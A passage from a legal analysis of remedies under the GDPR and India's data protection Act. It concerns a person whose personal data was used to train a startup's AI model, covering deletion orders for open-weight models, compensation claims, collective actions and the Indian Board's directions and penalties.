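If the startup has published its weights, an order to delete the model reaches only the copies the startup controls. Rite Aid could tell third parties to delete its algorithms because it knew who they were. The developer of an open model may not know who has copies, so deletion might do little for the woman.

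An authority could still order the developer to take down the official download and warn the recipients it knows. It could also publish its decision, which would make it hard for any company deploying the model in the EU to say it did not know about the breach. This would put pressure on banks and hospitals, but not on someone running the model at home or a company not covered by the GDPR. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to examine open models before release.

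### Damages and collective actions

The EDPB's opinion leaves civil liability to other rules. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person can claim compensation for financial loss or for non-material damage such as distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR without damage does not entitle a person to compensation, but that the damage need not be serious.

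In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data, even briefly, can itself be damage, and suggested that about €100 in compensation might be appropriate. The case concerned strangers who had scraped data on some 533 million Facebook users. The woman could argue that the startup took control of her data in the same way. The startup would reply that the friend's post was already public, so the training took nothing further from her. That reply is weaker if the chatbot reveals the divorce to people who would never have found the post. She would also have to show that the startup used the post, which is difficult without a searchable list of sources.

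Few people would sue for €100, but a million such claims would come to €100 million. An EU directive that has applied since June 2023 lets approved organisations seek injunctions or compensation for groups of consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR. Each country decides whether people must opt in to an action or are included unless they opt out, but people living abroad must always opt in. People whose data was scraped are hard to gather because many don't know they are affected, and a developer could dispute whether people it never dealt with are its "consumers". Seeking an injunction avoids much of this difficulty because the organisation need not prove each person's loss. The consumer organisation that sued Meta in Cologne sought one. No European court appears to have awarded damages for training a model on scraped personal data.

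### What India's Act offers

Once the main duties in India's Act are in force, section 33 will require the Data Protection Board to consider whether a company gained from training without a legal basis. But the maximum penalty is fixed at ₹50 crore, while the GDPR's can rise with turnover, so a large developer could treat the Indian penalty as a business expense.

The Act does not mention deleting models, but section 27 lets the Board issue binding directions that it considers necessary for its functions, after it hears the company and records its own reasons. This power is broad enough to support an order to erase a dataset, and perhaps a model, though a developer would argue that such a drastic power needs clearer wording. The Board can also accept a voluntary undertaking under section 32, so a company might agree to retrain its model to end the proceedings. If the Board has penalised a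 company at least twice, it can advise the government to block public access to the company's service.

None of this compensates the woman, and the Act gives her no right to damages. It also repeals section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which had allowed some compensation claims. She could try an ordinary civil claim for invasion of privacy and argue that the Act's bar on civil courts does not apply because the Board cannot award compensation.
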